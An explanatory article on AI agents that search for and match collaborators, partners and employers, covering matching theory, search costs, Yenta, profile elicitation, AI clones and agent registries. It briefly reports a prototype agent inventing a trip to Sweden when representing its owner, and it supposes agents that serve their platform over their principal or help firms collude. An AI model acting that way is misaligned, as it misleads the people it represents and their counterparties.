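# AI agents that search for and match collaborators on behalf of the people they represent

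## What it means to let an AI agent look for partners

A matchmaking agent is an AI system that looks for collaborators, employers, romantic partners or business partners on behalf of a person or an organisation. It keeps a description of what the person or organisation wants, compares it with thousands of others, exchanges messages with people or their agents, and proposes an introduction when a pair looks promising. Headhunters, estate agents, marriage brokers and well-connected academics have long done this work, and software has attempted parts of it since at least the 1990s. Language models allow software to attempt more of it, because they can read a description of what someone is looking for in ordinary prose and reply in ordinary prose.

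Economists call the party an agent acts for its *principal*. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues use the word broadly in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on what AI agents may do to markets. They count both a job seeker with an assistant and the company whose software answers her as principals. The *counterparty* is whoever is on the other side of a possible match, together with their own agent if they have one. Principals give their agents widely varying amounts of authority, from only reporting names to negotiating terms and booking the first meeting.

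Two imagined cases show what the work involves. In the first, a biologist has two years of measurements and suspects that her usual methods of analysis do not fit them. She needs a statistician who will help in return for co-authorship. In the second, two hospitals each want a partner to study a disease too rare for either to study alone. Neither knows that the other has suitable records. They cannot simply share patient data with outsiders, and they are reluctant to reveal how few patients they have.

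### A partner can refuse

In a *matching market*, a person must both choose a partner and be chosen by them. The biologist can choose the statistician, but he is choosing too, and he may have better projects to choose from than hers. Jobs, university places and marriages also work this way. Buying a gas grill does not, because the shop will sell one to anyone with the money.

A collaborator's value also depends on who they work with, whereas a good grill is good in most gardens, so no single ranking of statisticians can suit every biologist. A statistician who has spent his career on clinical trials may have little to offer someone with sequencing data, and two able people can still wreck a project because one wants weekly calls and the other answers email at midnight.

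Gu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *CoWeaver*, built a matching system for scientists around this difference. Its core is a score for a requester, a candidate and a task:

M = g × [λC + (1 − λ)N]

Here C measures how much of the requester's missing capability the candidate covers, and N measures how well the task meets the candidate's own needs. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the system adjusts it as users accept or reject its suggestions. The gate g excludes any pair that breaks a hard constraint, however well the pair scores otherwise.

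Suppose λ is 0.5. Statistician A could cover 0.9 of what the biologist lacks, but the biologist's project meets only 0.1 of what A is looking for, so the pair scores 0.5. Statistician B could cover 0.7 and would get 0.6 of what B wants, so that pair scores 0.65. A search engine that ranked by skill alone would put A first, but A would probably turn the biologist down.

The formula still gives too little weight to the chance that a candidate will refuse. A third candidate who covered the whole gap and gained nothing would also score 0.5, the same as A, because the formula adds the two sides' benefits, so a large benefit to one can make up for none to the other. People with nothing to gain usually say no. Gu and colleagues add a second stage, in which a language model simulates a short negotiation between the two parties, but they evaluated the system on 20 synthetic tasks with 20 synthetic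 candidates each, so they did not test whether real people would accept.

### What searching costs

The time, money and attention spent finding and judging a counterparty are *search costs*, which are part of the transaction costs of using a market. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that transaction costs do much to explain how firms organise themselves. Building on Coase, Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost, because these tasks are largely clerical and analytical. They expect people to use an agent when it decides better than they would, and also when it decides about as well, or even a little worse, but saves them a lot of effort.

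Some of this searching replaces work that people or their brokers already do, but the larger effect may come from searches that "would not have been attempted at all". Suppose an afternoon of asking around gives the biologist a one-in-twenty chance of finding a willing statistician, and the collaboration would be worth ten working days to her. The expected gain is half a day, no more than the time she would spend asking, so she does something else. If an agent does the asking and she spends ten minutes reading its suggestions, the same odds become worth taking. An agent can also keep looking for months after a person would have given up. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer rental in 2027.

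The agent saves work only for the biologist it represents. The statistician still has to read the messages he receives, and he may be worse off than before if every biologist's agent writes to him. Economists call this problem congestion.

Experimental evidence indicates that search costs keep real collaborations from forming. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, reports on a grant competition at Harvard Medical School in which researchers were randomly assigned to 90-minute structured sessions for sharing information. The school and its affiliated hospitals and institutes employ 11,000 faculty, according to a World Bank blog post. Attending the same session raised a pair's probability of applying for a grant together by 75%. The Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the paper reports a rise from 0.16% to 0.28%,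 or roughly one extra joint application for every 830 pairs.

That is a large relative effect among people who already shared an institution and its funding announcements. It supports the first half of the argument, that good pairs fail to form because the two people never learn enough about each other. The second half, that an agent would serve the same purpose as the sessions, needs more evidence. In ninety minutes of conversation, people can judge each other's temperament and seriousness as well as exchange information, but an agent that trades written profiles may pass on only the information. A joint application also may not lead to a finished project.

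The effect was stronger among researchers in the same specialisation, which is discouraging for the biologist. People tend to prefer working with those who resemble them. *Engineering serendipity*, a study of when shared knowledge leads to new knowledge, lists this preference alongside the effort of searching as a limit on who works with whom. Making the search easier does not change the preference.

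Experience with earlier technology gives a further reason for caution. By 2008 scientists had plenty of searchable directories, including one with more than 480,000 profiles of researchers and other professionals. *Facebook for Scientists*, a 2008 article on how collaborations begin, found no evaluations of such systems and judged from anecdotal evidence that they played no significant role in starting collaborations. The directories made it easier to find names, but not to judge the people or get them to agree to collaborate.

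Shahidi and colleagues make a similar point about shopping. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making comparison easy, but the differences largely survived. One explanation they offer is that searching takes people time, which becomes more valuable as they become more productive. An agent saves its principal the time spent searching, but the principal still has to read the proposals and attend the meetings.

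Shahidi and colleagues say agents will catch on first in markets where the stakes are high and there are many possible counterparties who take a lot of effort to evaluate. Job search, housing, dating, freelance hiring and start-up funding all fit this description. They add markets in which one side knows much more or deals much more often than the other, as an estate agent does compared with a family that buys a house once a decade. As a rule of thumb, they suggest looking for markets where people already hire human agents or where a large platform makes the matches.

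The hospitals meet most of these conditions. A failed study wastes years, and judging a partner means examining its data, approvals and staff, though the pool of candidates is small. The biologist is a harder case, because hardly anyone works as a broker between biologists and statisticians when there is so little money in it. The rule of thumb therefore misses searches that nobody attempts today, and is better at finding markets where agents will replace brokers than markets where they will create something new.

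Choosing a collaborator looks much more like buying a house than selling one, so it raises a difficulty that the same chapter describes for home buyers. A seller cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer cares about dozens of things, and small errors in reporting that many preferences can add up to a bad choice. Shahidi and colleagues expect the number of such considerations to be a key predictor of whether people use an agent.

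### From Yenta to background networking

Leonard Foner built an agent of this kind at the MIT Media Lab in the 1990s. He had noticed that people on the early internet could find only those who wrote in public, so two doctors might study the same literature on similar cases without learning of each other. *Yenta* (Foner, 1997) describes a program to introduce such people.

Each user ran a copy of Yenta, which worked in the background for hours or weeks. The program went through the user's mail, newsgroup articles and files and turned each document into a list of weighted keywords, with rare words counting for more. It then grouped similar documents, and each group stood for one interest. To find other people, a copy contacted one other copy, compared groups with it, and retrieved its records of the copies it had recently encountered. It then contacted the most promising of those. Foner likened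 this to asking a friend about stereos and getting the name of someone who had been talking about them lately.

He avoided a central server because the work of comparing every user with every other grows with the square of the number of users, and because a single accident or break-in at a machine that stores everybody's interests could affect them all. Other early designs also relied on referral. In *A Referral-Based Recommender System for E-Commerce*, Mo likewise gave each user an agent that found experts through chains of introductions.

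The MIT Media Lab described the goal for Yenta as "ubiquitous deployment across the Internet". In simulations of up to 1,000 copies, Yenta's agents found others with the same interests reasonably fast, but there is much less evidence from real use. *Political Artifacts and Personal Privacy* (Foner, 1999) reports a pilot among MIT users with no more than 50 copies running at any time, and analyses 21 of them over about 25 days. Those 21 joined 89 groups of agents with similar interests, but a single copy accounted for 50 of these. Some groups were spurious because the software mistook mail headers and signature blocks for shared interests. Foner's selected statistics cover documents, groups and network traffic but not introductions, so they do not show whether Yenta brought any two people together.

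Better text processing would have fixed the mail headers, but Yenta would still have matched the biologist with other biologists, because her files are full of biology. Yenta had data only on what its users read and wrote, not on what expertise they lacked. Yet in a survey that Gu and colleagues report, 81% of respondents described their most important collaborator as partly or highly complementary in expertise.

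The research organisation Forethought has proposed a successor, "background networking", that starts from what people want. It is one of the designs in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, and its two main components are profiles and a registry. The sketches belong to a series that Cotton-Barratt (2026) introduced in February 2026 in *Design sketches for a more sensible world*.

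A *profile* is a stored description of what the principal wants, offers and refuses. Users who don't want to describe themselves can give the system access to their social media posts, search history and chatbot conversations, and a language model turns these into a private summary. More active users can state their wishes in a chat. The system can also interview people about what it is least certain of. Organisations can sign up too, so each hospital could have its own profile.

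Profiles go into a *registry*, a searchable collection of wants and offers whose entries are partly private. Agents search it and see just enough about a possible counterparty to judge whether to look further. When an agent finds something especially promising, it notifies its principal or passes the lead to other software that takes the first steps towards a connection. The biologist might hear nothing for three months and then get a message that a statistician in another city wants messy biological data for a methods paper.

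Forethought judges that such tools are feasible with current AI systems, but warns that profiles could enable surveillance if they leak and collusion if they stay completely secret. A registry with few people in it also finds few matches, so Forethought recommends starting with small communities. Its design exists only on paper, unlike Yenta, which had faults but was a working system.

### What people can use in late 2026

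Existing services do parts of the task. The best-known are platforms such as LinkedIn for professional contacts, Upwork for freelance work and Tinder for dating. They store profiles and recommend people, but users still do the searching, judging and writing themselves. According to Shahidi and colleagues, most matching platforms still use fairly simple recommendation systems that show everyone the same "best" options and leave many users unmatched.

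Recruiting has gone furthest in handing parts of that job to software. Employers use AI to conduct interviews, and Shahidi and colleagues cite a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which job seekers could do better with an AI interviewer than with a human one. Applicants use AI to write, and Shahidi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton in which algorithmic help with résumés increased hiring. In both experiments, the software improved one stage of the application after the applicant had found the employer without it.

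The background search that Forethought describes for professional networking is still a proposal. A more complete example is MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where AI agents have profiles and approach one another on behalf of their owners.

Most AI systems for matching research collaborators are still announcements or prototypes. The University of Glasgow's *AI for Academic Synergy* (2025) announced a system to recommend collaborators and sources of funding. The university hopes it will particularly help junior researchers who have few contacts, and was still developing it in December 2025. The design uses only public information, which protects privacy but limits what the system can take into account. A biologist could use it to find out what a statistician has published, but probably not whether the statistician has time for another project. CoWeaver is a prototype with working code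 that has been evaluated on invented people.

### The steps, and how each can fail

The task has eight steps, which overlap in practice. For example, a hospital will start checking a partner's identity before it finishes deciding what to reveal.

1. The principal tells the agent what it wants. The biologist's profile may describe her field in detail and never mention that she needs a statistician.
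2. The agent finds candidates and draws up a shortlist. A suitable statistician who describes his work in unfamiliar terms never appears on it.
3. Some rule decides who is paired with whom. A bad rule leaves a biologist and a statistician with other partners when both would rather work together.
4. The system limits requests. Without a limit, two hundred agents write to the same well-known statistician and he stops reading any of them.
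5. The two sides reveal information. One hospital discloses its patient numbers early, and the other loses interest and keeps the figures.
6. Each side verifies the other. The "hospital" that wants to pool records turns out to be a data broker.
7. The principal checks its own agent. The agent may have taken the first acceptable offer without comparing it with the rest, or it may serve the platform that supplied it.
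8. Someone guards against matches that harm outsiders. Two firms that should be bidding against each other for a hospital's contract find, through their agents, that they would both prefer a higher price.

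## Telling the agent what its principal wants

The biologist knows that she needs a statistician, roughly what kind, and what she can offer him in return. Her agent starts without this information, and a mistake in the profile affects every search. Shahidi and colleagues trace such mistakes to both principals and agents. Principals cannot fully state what they want, because nobody can rank every possible collaborator and few people can explain why they enjoyed working with one colleague and dreaded working with another. Agents also misinterpret what principals do state, or make up what is missing. Better language models should reduce the misinterpretations, but they help less when a principal has left something out, because there is no statement to interpret.

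### Four ways to build a profile

The simplest profile is a completed form. The principal picks a discipline, a location and a number of hours a week from a designer's lists. A short form takes minutes, but forms can get long. The dating site OkCupid once had people answer 90 to 100 questions, according to Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*. Some forms also collect preferences about combinations. In Course Match, a system for assigning students to courses, students put a value on each course and can mark pairs that are worth more or less together than separately (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*).

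The typical error of a form is to leave out a preference that its designer never thought of. A form for researchers will have a box for "statistics" but probably none for "willing to work with a spreadsheet that three students labelled differently". The loss of privacy is fairly small and easy to see, since the principal reveals only the answers she gives. Those answers are also the easiest to copy and sort, which matters if one of them is her age or salary.

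A paragraph of free text takes five or ten minutes to write and has room for details such as the spreadsheet. Its usual weakness is that writers leave out what they take for granted. The biologist may not mention that her statistician must write in English, or may write "soon" when she means before her grant report in March. People also reveal more in prose than they need to. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025), people described the online tasks they liked, and one participant wanted to avoid anything about animals because an earlier task had contained upsetting material without a warning. A tick box would have recorded only the dislike. Knowing the reason helps an agent generalise, perhaps to other graphic material, but anyone who reads the profile also learns something about the participant.

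An agent can also interview its principal, which might take from twenty minutes to two hours. An interview can bring out things the principal would never have thought to write down, but it can also create preferences. Suppose the agent asks the biologist whether she would rather work with someone senior. She has never considered it but says yes because it sounds sensible, and her profile now excludes good junior statisticians. Follow-up questions may also add less than one would expect. In Strange Loop Canon's simulated market, most of the gain over a form came from a language model reading free text, though the simulated customers had fixed preferences over six attributes and so had nothing to discover by talking. Interviews also carry a privacy risk because they produce a long transcript. People often explain what they want by telling a story about a former colleague, who has not agreed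 to appear in it.

The last method is to infer the profile from messages, files and browsing. This takes almost none of the principal's time, but it tends to mistake habits for wishes, as Yenta did. Messages are also becoming worse evidence of who someone is, because AI may have written them. Pearl (2026), in *More Evidence Emerges That Dating Is Becoming a Bleak, AI-Powered Office Job*, reports a Match Group survey of 3,000 British singles in which 39% of respondents, and 66% of Gen Z, had used AI in some form in their dating lives. One man guessed that two "Claudes were probably just chatting away behind the scenes". An agent that studied his messages could mistake Claude's wording for evidence of his own tastes.

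Paying to meet a particular person is stronger evidence of interest than lingering over a photograph. Amata, a matchmaking service in New York, has users buy a $20 token when they accept a date that its AI matchmaker proposes. Its spokesperson says this leads to about 2,000 first dates a month, according to Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026). The payment doesn't show what made the person attractive, though.

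Inferring what the principal wants from her personal data poses the greatest privacy risk. A mailbox holds medical appointments, quarrels and other people's letters, and a leak would expose all of it. Language models also let companies use such material in more ways. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an ordinary recommendation system works only in the setting it was trained for, so Netflix's system cannot recommend financial products even if viewing habits contain relevant clues. A language model can use almost any text as evidence about almost anything. A principal who agreed to let it read her email for one purpose may not have realized what else it could infer.

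Many people will accept this trade-off, because describing oneself is tedious. *Can AI improve your dating life?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, calling online dating and matchmaking "a form of labor." The biologist can avoid most of the tedium without giving the agent access to her mailbox. She could give it her last three papers and her project description, then correct the profile it drafts and answer a few questions about what is still missing. That should take her about half an hour.

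### The biologist's profile

After that half-hour, her profile might read as follows.

*The project.* I have weekly measurements of gene activity in 60 plants over two years, with gaps where equipment failed. My usual models assume that measurements are independent, but these aren't. I need someone to choose a better model, fit it and defend it to reviewers.

I offer co-authorship and permission to use the data in a separate methods paper once ours is out. I have no money to pay anyone.

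*Firm requirements.*

- The person has analysed repeated measurements with missing values, in published work or in code that I can inspect.
- The person can start before March.
- The person will not pass the data to anyone else.

*Preferences I would trade.*

- I would like someone who has worked with biologists, but I would give that up for real expertise in missing data.
- I would like a call every two weeks. Once a month is fine with someone who answers email within a few days.
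- A similar time zone would be convenient, but it matters less to me than either of these.

*Ask me first.*

- Before you reveal the species or my institution.
- If the candidate wants to be first author.
- If the candidate already works with a group that studies the same genes.
- If the candidate is not a statistician but meets the firm requirements.

Several firm requirements together shrink the pool faster than people expect. If each of five unrelated requirements rules out half of 200 statisticians, about six are left. Each firm requirement works like the gate in CoWeaver's score, so the biologist should make something firm only if she would turn down an otherwise perfect collaborator over it. "Must be a statistician" shouldn't be firm, since a physicist who has spent ten years on incomplete time series might do the job better.

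She states her preferences as trade-offs because scores alone are hard to use. If she gave both regular calls and expertise eight out of ten, her agent could not tell how many missed calls she would accept to get an expert. If she says she would accept monthly calls from someone who answers email, the agent can check a real candidate against that. Rusak and colleagues imagine a travelling nurse who will work night shifts "if the pay compensates", but an agent would still need to ask how much pay would be enough.

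Shahidi and colleagues use the term meta-rationality for an agent's ability to judge when to act alone and when to defer to its principal. A rough rule is to ask whenever the expected loss from a wrong guess exceeds the burden of the interruption. Suppose a misunderstanding about authorship would waste three working weeks, or 120 hours, and the agent has a 1% chance of guessing wrong. The expected loss is over an hour, while answering a question takes the principal two minutes. She would not want to be asked about time zones in the same way. An agent that asks about everything saves her no work, because she has to answer messages instead of writing a profile.

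### Descriptions and rankings

Economists have long known procedures that would allocate jobs or courses well if people reported their preferences in full. Rusak and colleagues tested whether a short written description could replace a full report. They recruited workers through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys and do similar tasks, and analysed data from 781 of them. Each participant wrote instructions for a friend who would choose Prolific tasks on their behalf, including anything the friend should avoid. The researchers offered participants a bonus for describing their tastes accurately.

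Participants then ranked 50 tasks, which they saw in random order. The tasks paid between $10 and $20 an hour, took from 5 to 45 minutes and ranged from puzzles to political surveys. Most participants carefully placed their favourites at the top, sometimes put a few tasks they disliked at the bottom, and left much of the middle where it was. Sorting a random list of 50 items takes at least 39 moves on average, but the participants' final lists were on average only about 19 moves away from their random starting order. In a companion study, teams of MBA students ranked 31 company projects, knowing that the ranking would determine what they worked on for a semester. They had days to do it but also left their lists partly unsorted, though less so.

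A language model then used each description to estimate a number *p* for every task. This was the probability at which the participant would be indifferent between getting that task for certain and entering a lottery that gave their favourite task with probability *p* and their least favourite otherwise. A task with a *p* of 0.7 is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the least favourite to 1 for the favourite. Economists call such numbers cardinal utilities. Unlike a ranking, they show how much better the first choice is than the second. The researchers took each participant's favourite task from the ranking, not the description, and gave it to the model as the top of the scale.

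The model's orderings agreed with the human rankings far better than random orderings did. Agreement was closer for participants who had moved more tasks around, with a correlation of −0.38 between the number of moves and the amount of disagreement. Rusak and colleagues infer that careless rankings make the model look worse than it is, which is plausible, but conscientious participants may also have written better descriptions.

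For a cleaner test, the researchers invited everyone back two days later, and 704 people returned. Each chose among up to three tasks without knowing where they came from. One procedure had assigned a task using the model's utilities. Another had taken participants in random order and given each the remaining task they had ranked highest. The third task came from a game in which each person applied for one job and risked getting nothing.

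When participants were grouped with people of different tastes, about 45% picked the task from the application game, about 35% picked the one based on rankings, and fewer picked the one based on the model. When everyone in a group wanted similar tasks, the model's share rose substantially, but the task based on people's own rankings was the most popular choice. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which says that participants preferred the model's matches to "simpler alternatives" under heavy competition. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of using descriptions from that of using rankings, because it used a different allocation procedure for each. A fairer test would use the same procedure for both.

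The experiment does show that a paragraph contains enough information to rank 50 options much better than chance. Writing that paragraph takes the principal no more effort when there are 5,000 options. Strange Loop Canon describes a newer experiment by the same researchers in which people ranked between 10 and 100 options. As the list grew, people's effort levelled off and their choices became less stable, while the results from descriptions read by AI worsened much less. A written profile should therefore help most when the list of potential collaborators is long.

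Prolific tasks, however, are easy to describe. A couple of sentences cover what a task involves, how long it takes and what it pays, and only the participant has to agree to the match. A potential spouse or co-author has far more traits that matter, and many of them do not appear in any description.

### Why two meetings might beat unlimited clones

A more ambitious kind of profile is an AI clone, a model built to imitate a particular person so that others can test their compatibility with that person. Some dating platforms already simulate conversations between users' clones. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) concludes that such a platform might produce worse matches than meeting two people in person, even if it had an unlimited supply of candidates.

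In her model, each person has *k* traits, such as intellectual curiosity, style of humour or attitude to punctuality. The searcher is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, and everyone else is scattered evenly through it. The searcher wants someone similar, so the payoff from a match falls with the distance between the two people, and every trait counts equally. In person, the searcher meets *m* people, sees exactly how far away each one is, and chooses the nearest. On the platform, each clone equals the real person plus a random error with variance σ² on every trait. The platform picks the candidate whose clone is nearest to the searcher's clone, but the payoff still depends on the distance between the real people.

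With one trait, the nearest of *m* people met in person is on average 1/(*m* + 1) away, which shrinks towards zero as *m* grows. Searching more clones does not bring the distance to zero, because even clones that match perfectly contain errors in how they represent people. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.05, meeting 17 people beats searching any number of clones. Liang proves that some finite number of meetings suffices for any number of traits, and that two are enough when the number of traits is large enough. In her simulation with σ² = 0.05, two meetings beat a platform with 10,000 clones once there were 150 or more traits.

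The margin is tiny, and two meetings beat the platform at this point mainly because neither method achieves much. Nearly all the volume of a 150-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so nearly everyone is almost exactly 1 away from the centre. Under Liang's formulas, a random stranger is 0.993 away on average, and the better of two strangers is 0.990 away. Even the best of a thousand people met in person would be about 0.95 away.

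The result also depends on how large the clone's error is relative to the variation between people. Because everyone has to fit inside the same ball, the variance of each trait is 1/(*k* + 2), which shrinks as traits are added, while the clone's error stays the same size. With one trait, an error variance of 0.05 is 15% of the variance between people, so the clone is a decent likeness. With 150 traits, the same error is 7.6 times the variance between people, and the clone is mostly noise.

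Suppose instead that every trait follows a bell curve with variance 1, however many traits there are, and that each clone adds an independent, normally distributed error with variance *s*². Someone whose clone scores *c* on a trait has an expected true score of *c*/(1 + *s*²), with a remaining variance of *s*²/(1 + *s*²). Two people whose clones match exactly have the same expected score, so the difference between their true scores has variance 2*s*²/(1 + *s*²). Adding up *k* traits gives

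expected squared distance = 2*k* × *s*²/(1 + *s*²)

for a perfect clone match, against 2*k* for two strangers. The *k* cancels when one divides the first quantity by the second, so a perfect match removes the same share of the distance whether there are 5 traits or 500. If *s*² is 0.05, less than 5% of the squared distance remains. If the error is as large as the variation between people, half remains.

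A perfect match on 150 traits would require an impossibly large pool, so the formula overstates how well the platform performs. Even so, a rough calculation with 150 traits, *s*² = 0.05 and 10,000 candidates puts the best clone match at about two-thirds of a stranger's squared distance, compared with about 94% for the better of two people met in person. This reverses Liang's result for 150 traits.

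Liang is right that her mechanism does not need a ball, but it does need clones that get worse, relative to the differences between people, as people get more complicated. If the variance of each trait still shrank in proportion to 1/*k* while the clone's error stayed fixed, the meetings would win with bell curves too, given enough traits, so replacing the ball is not what reverses the result. A perfect clone match would reduce squared distance by a share that falls roughly as 1/*k*, while the better of two meetings would reduce it by a share that falls only as 1/√*k*.

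An agent that learns about a person from a single two-hour interview has to divide that time among all the person's traits, so its error on each trait should grow with the number of traits, as in Liang's model. The bell-curve version describes an agent that gets more material for each additional trait. Liang also notes that better accuracy keeps improving matches after a larger pool has stopped helping. A dating service with a million users and thin profiles should therefore improve the profiles before it tries to add more users.

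For the biologist, few traits matter and she can check most of them, so a large search over decent profiles should work well. A search for a spouse is closer to the case Liang considers. Even there, Liang's comparison favours meetings in one respect, because people in the model judge each other without error as soon as they meet. Real people make mistakes in person too, such as hiring a charming colleague who then does no work, so the comparison should allow for some error in meetings.

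Most agents would combine the two searches by using profiles to shortlist people for the principal to meet. Liang conjectures that this adds little when there are a large number of traits, because her platform's best candidates would look almost like random strangers. But if clones were as accurate as those in the bell-curve version, a shortlist would be well worth having.

Her model also implies that people who share little personal data with the platform may miss out on good partners. Suppose half the candidates have shared plenty of data and half have shared little, but the groups are otherwise identical. The platform will choose someone from the data-rich group more often, because an accurate clone of a similar person is more likely to match the searcher's clone closely. In a large pool with ten traits and small errors, the data-poor group gets only about 12% of the matches if its error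 variance is twice that of the other group.

### How good the imitations are

The most favourable evidence for clones comes from a study by Park and colleagues, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reviews. Park's team interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The participants and their agents both answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The agents matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, their agents give the same answer 68% of the time.

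Agents that had only demographic information, such as age and sex, scored about 70% on the same scale, about 15 points below agents that had a two-hour interview. That difference may matter more for matching than the total score, since an agent can score well by knowing what people of a certain kind usually think. *Who are you?* (2026) calls this problem insufficient individuation, where a model can match a population without capturing what distinguishes a particular person. A matchmaker needs to know those distinguishing details. Two biologists of the same age and training may give similar answers to most survey questions and still handle criticism of a draft in completely different ways.

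Surveys are also an easy test. *Identity from the Outside* notes that Park's result concerns recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks, and does not establish whether people who know someone well could tell that person from their clone in conversation. *Who are you?* proposes a stricter test, the Personal Imitation Game, which compares how well AI systems and a person's own friends can imitate that person. Friends are a sensible benchmark for matchmaking because they already do it. If a friend can imitate the biologist better than her agent can, she may be better off letting the friend describe her.

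In spring 2026, a WIRED journalist tried Pixel Societies, a simulated world in which personal agents meet one another to find compatible colleagues, friends and partners for their owners. Three developers in London had started building it at a University College London hackathon in March. The journalist's agent was built from much less material than a two-hour interview provides. It had only a few questionnaire answers and links to his social media. According to Financiarul's *AI-ul care iti traieste un milion de vieti*, which retells his account, the agent talked in journalistic clichés, cut conversations short by proposing to skip the pleasantries, and invented a reporting trip to Sweden.

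The agent still arranged coffees, beers and meetings with other people's agents, according to Urgente24's *El fin del levante tradicional*, another retelling. In Liang's model, an error is a small random change to a trait, equally likely in either direction. The trip to Sweden is a different kind of error because it gives someone a specific, false reason to be interested. An agent that met this clone might recommend the journalist to someone who wanted to hear about Sweden, and neither person would learn of the mistake until they met in person.

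This was one journalist's experience with a prototype, so it doesn't show how often agents invent such details. The developers expect agents with more data to do better, and Park's results suggest that they will. But an agent with more data can still fill gaps with invented details. A simple precaution would be to tie every factual claim in a profile to something the principal wrote or confirmed, and to have the agent say "I don't know" if another agent asks about anything else. This would make the conversations duller, but that matters little when the aim is to find, for example, a statistician.

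### Whether anyone can predict a match before the meeting

Even a perfect clone of the principal would be of limited use if compatibility depended on something that neither person had before they met. The psychologists Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel tested this in 2017 with speed daters, who filled in long questionnaires about their traits and preferences before meeting. From the answers, a machine-learning model could partly predict how much each person would tend to desire others and be desired by them, but it could not predict which pairs would desire each other more than those tendencies implied.

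That last quantity is what a matchmaker sells. An algorithm that knows only who is popular can send everyone to the same few people, which doesn't help anyone much. Liang cites the study, along with later work by Joel and others, as evidence that a person's complexity can't be reduced to a few key traits. A less hopeful reading is that no questionnaire contains the information, in which case neither more answers nor a better model would help.

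*A Critical Review of the Literature* describes a later study by Eastwick and colleagues that followed 208 single people for seven months as they reported on 1,065 potential partners. Measures about a particular potential partner explained more of the variation in romantic interest than facts about the participant, such as personality, and few of those facts had any predictive value. An agent could ask its principal to judge a particular person in this way, but only after the principal had got to know that person.

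A few minutes together can produce some of the information that long questionnaires do not. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* reports three speed-dating studies at Northwestern University, where the dates lasted four minutes, and the University of Toronto. At both universities, people's first impressions helped to predict later romantic outcomes. The strongest predictors were how desirable everyone found a person and how compatible one particular dater felt with them. The earlier questionnaires had failed to predict this feeling of particular compatibility.

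Eastwick draws a similar conclusion about clones. According to Financiarul, he said of Pixel Societies that the best predictors of compatibility are the time two people spend together and whether there is a spark when they first meet, rather than their hobbies or stated preferences. For dating agents to work as advertised, AI would have to discover something about compatibility that people have not. That is possible, and years of someone's messages are much more informative than a questionnaire. But the researchers who could not predict attraction had real people's answers, which a clone usually has to guess.

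These are all studies of romance, and collaboration at work is probably easier to predict. A statistician can say before meeting the biologist whether he can handle missing data, has time before March and would accept co-authorship. It is harder to tell in advance whether the two will enjoy arguing about a model, just as it is with attraction.

An agent should therefore use the profile for what people can state in advance and arrange a short conversation early to learn the rest. Five fifteen-minute calls would take the biologist 75 minutes, less than she might spend trying to describe her ideal colleague in full. The calls would also improve her profile. After the second, she may realise that she cares whether a statistician can explain his methods in words she understands, which she never wrote down because everyone she had worked with could do it. Her agent should ask her about the call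 while she still remembers it, and look for what she valued in the next candidate.

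## Finding and shortlisting candidates

The biologist's agent first has to find five statisticians worth calling. It could search a central registry, send her request to a broker who passes it on, or ask other agents directly. These methods differ in who learns that she is looking and who could keep a good candidate from her.

### Registries, brokers and direct exchange

One search of a central registry covers every entry. *Co-TAP* (2025), a technical report on protocols for agents, describes a registry that tracks the status of each listed service and supports searches by meaning and by approximate wording. The registry's operator decides who gets in and whose entry appears first, and can read both the searches and the entries. If one of the hospitals looks for a partner with at least 40 patients who have a particular rare disease, the operator can guess what the hospital plans to study.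 A break-in exposes everyone at once, as Foner feared. Entries also go out of date, so a search may return a statistician who has been fully booked for a year.

Some registries check who is publishing. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) describes one for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to tools. Publishers log in through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and anyone who publishes under a company's web domain must prove they control that domain. These checks stop a stranger from publishing as Microsoft, but not from publishing false claims under his own name. Anyone can read the registry. In practice, a few applications query it and pass stored copies on to millions of users, so individual searches mostly go to those applications rather than to the registry's central operator.

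A broker keeps the profiles to itself. The biologist's agent sends her request to the broker, which forwards it to the statisticians it considers suitable, without naming her if she prefers. Other participants learn very little, but the broker learns nearly everything, including who turned down whom. A broker can also fail without anyone noticing. If the biologist gets no replies, she can't tell whether forty statisticians declined or the broker never forwarded her request because another client pays better.

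With direct exchange, agents ask their existing contacts, which ask others, as in Foner's Yenta. No operator holds everybody's profile, but each agent has to tell strangers something about what its principal wants, and nobody can expel a dishonest participant from the whole network. Coverage is also uneven. If every agent has 20 contacts, three rounds of introductions could in principle reach 8,000 agents, but contacts overlap, and the biologist's agent would mostly reach the agents of other biologists.

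The biologist has little to keep private and needs a collaborator she doesn't already know, so a registry suits her best. The hospitals would do better with a broker they both trust, unless they use cryptography to compare their records without one.

### What an agent card contains

Google released the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could describe themselves to one another and hand over tasks. Whoever runs an agent publishes an *agent card*, a short structured file at a fixed address on their website. In version 1.0 of the standard, a card has 14 fields, eight of them mandatory (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, *We Have All the Cards*, 2026). The main parts of a card for a statistician's project-finding agent might look like this.

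| Part of the card | Possible contents | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | "Finds research projects for Dr Reyes" | Whether Dr Reyes exists or has heard of the agent |
| Skills, with sample requests | "Models for repeated measurements with missing values" | Whether he is any good at them |
| Provider (optional) | A university department | Whether the department would vouch for him |
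| Interfaces and formats | Where to send messages, and in what form | Whether anyone replies |
| Security schemes (optional) | How a caller must log in | What happens to the data afterwards |
| Signature (optional) | Cryptographic evidence of who signed the card and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the contents are true |

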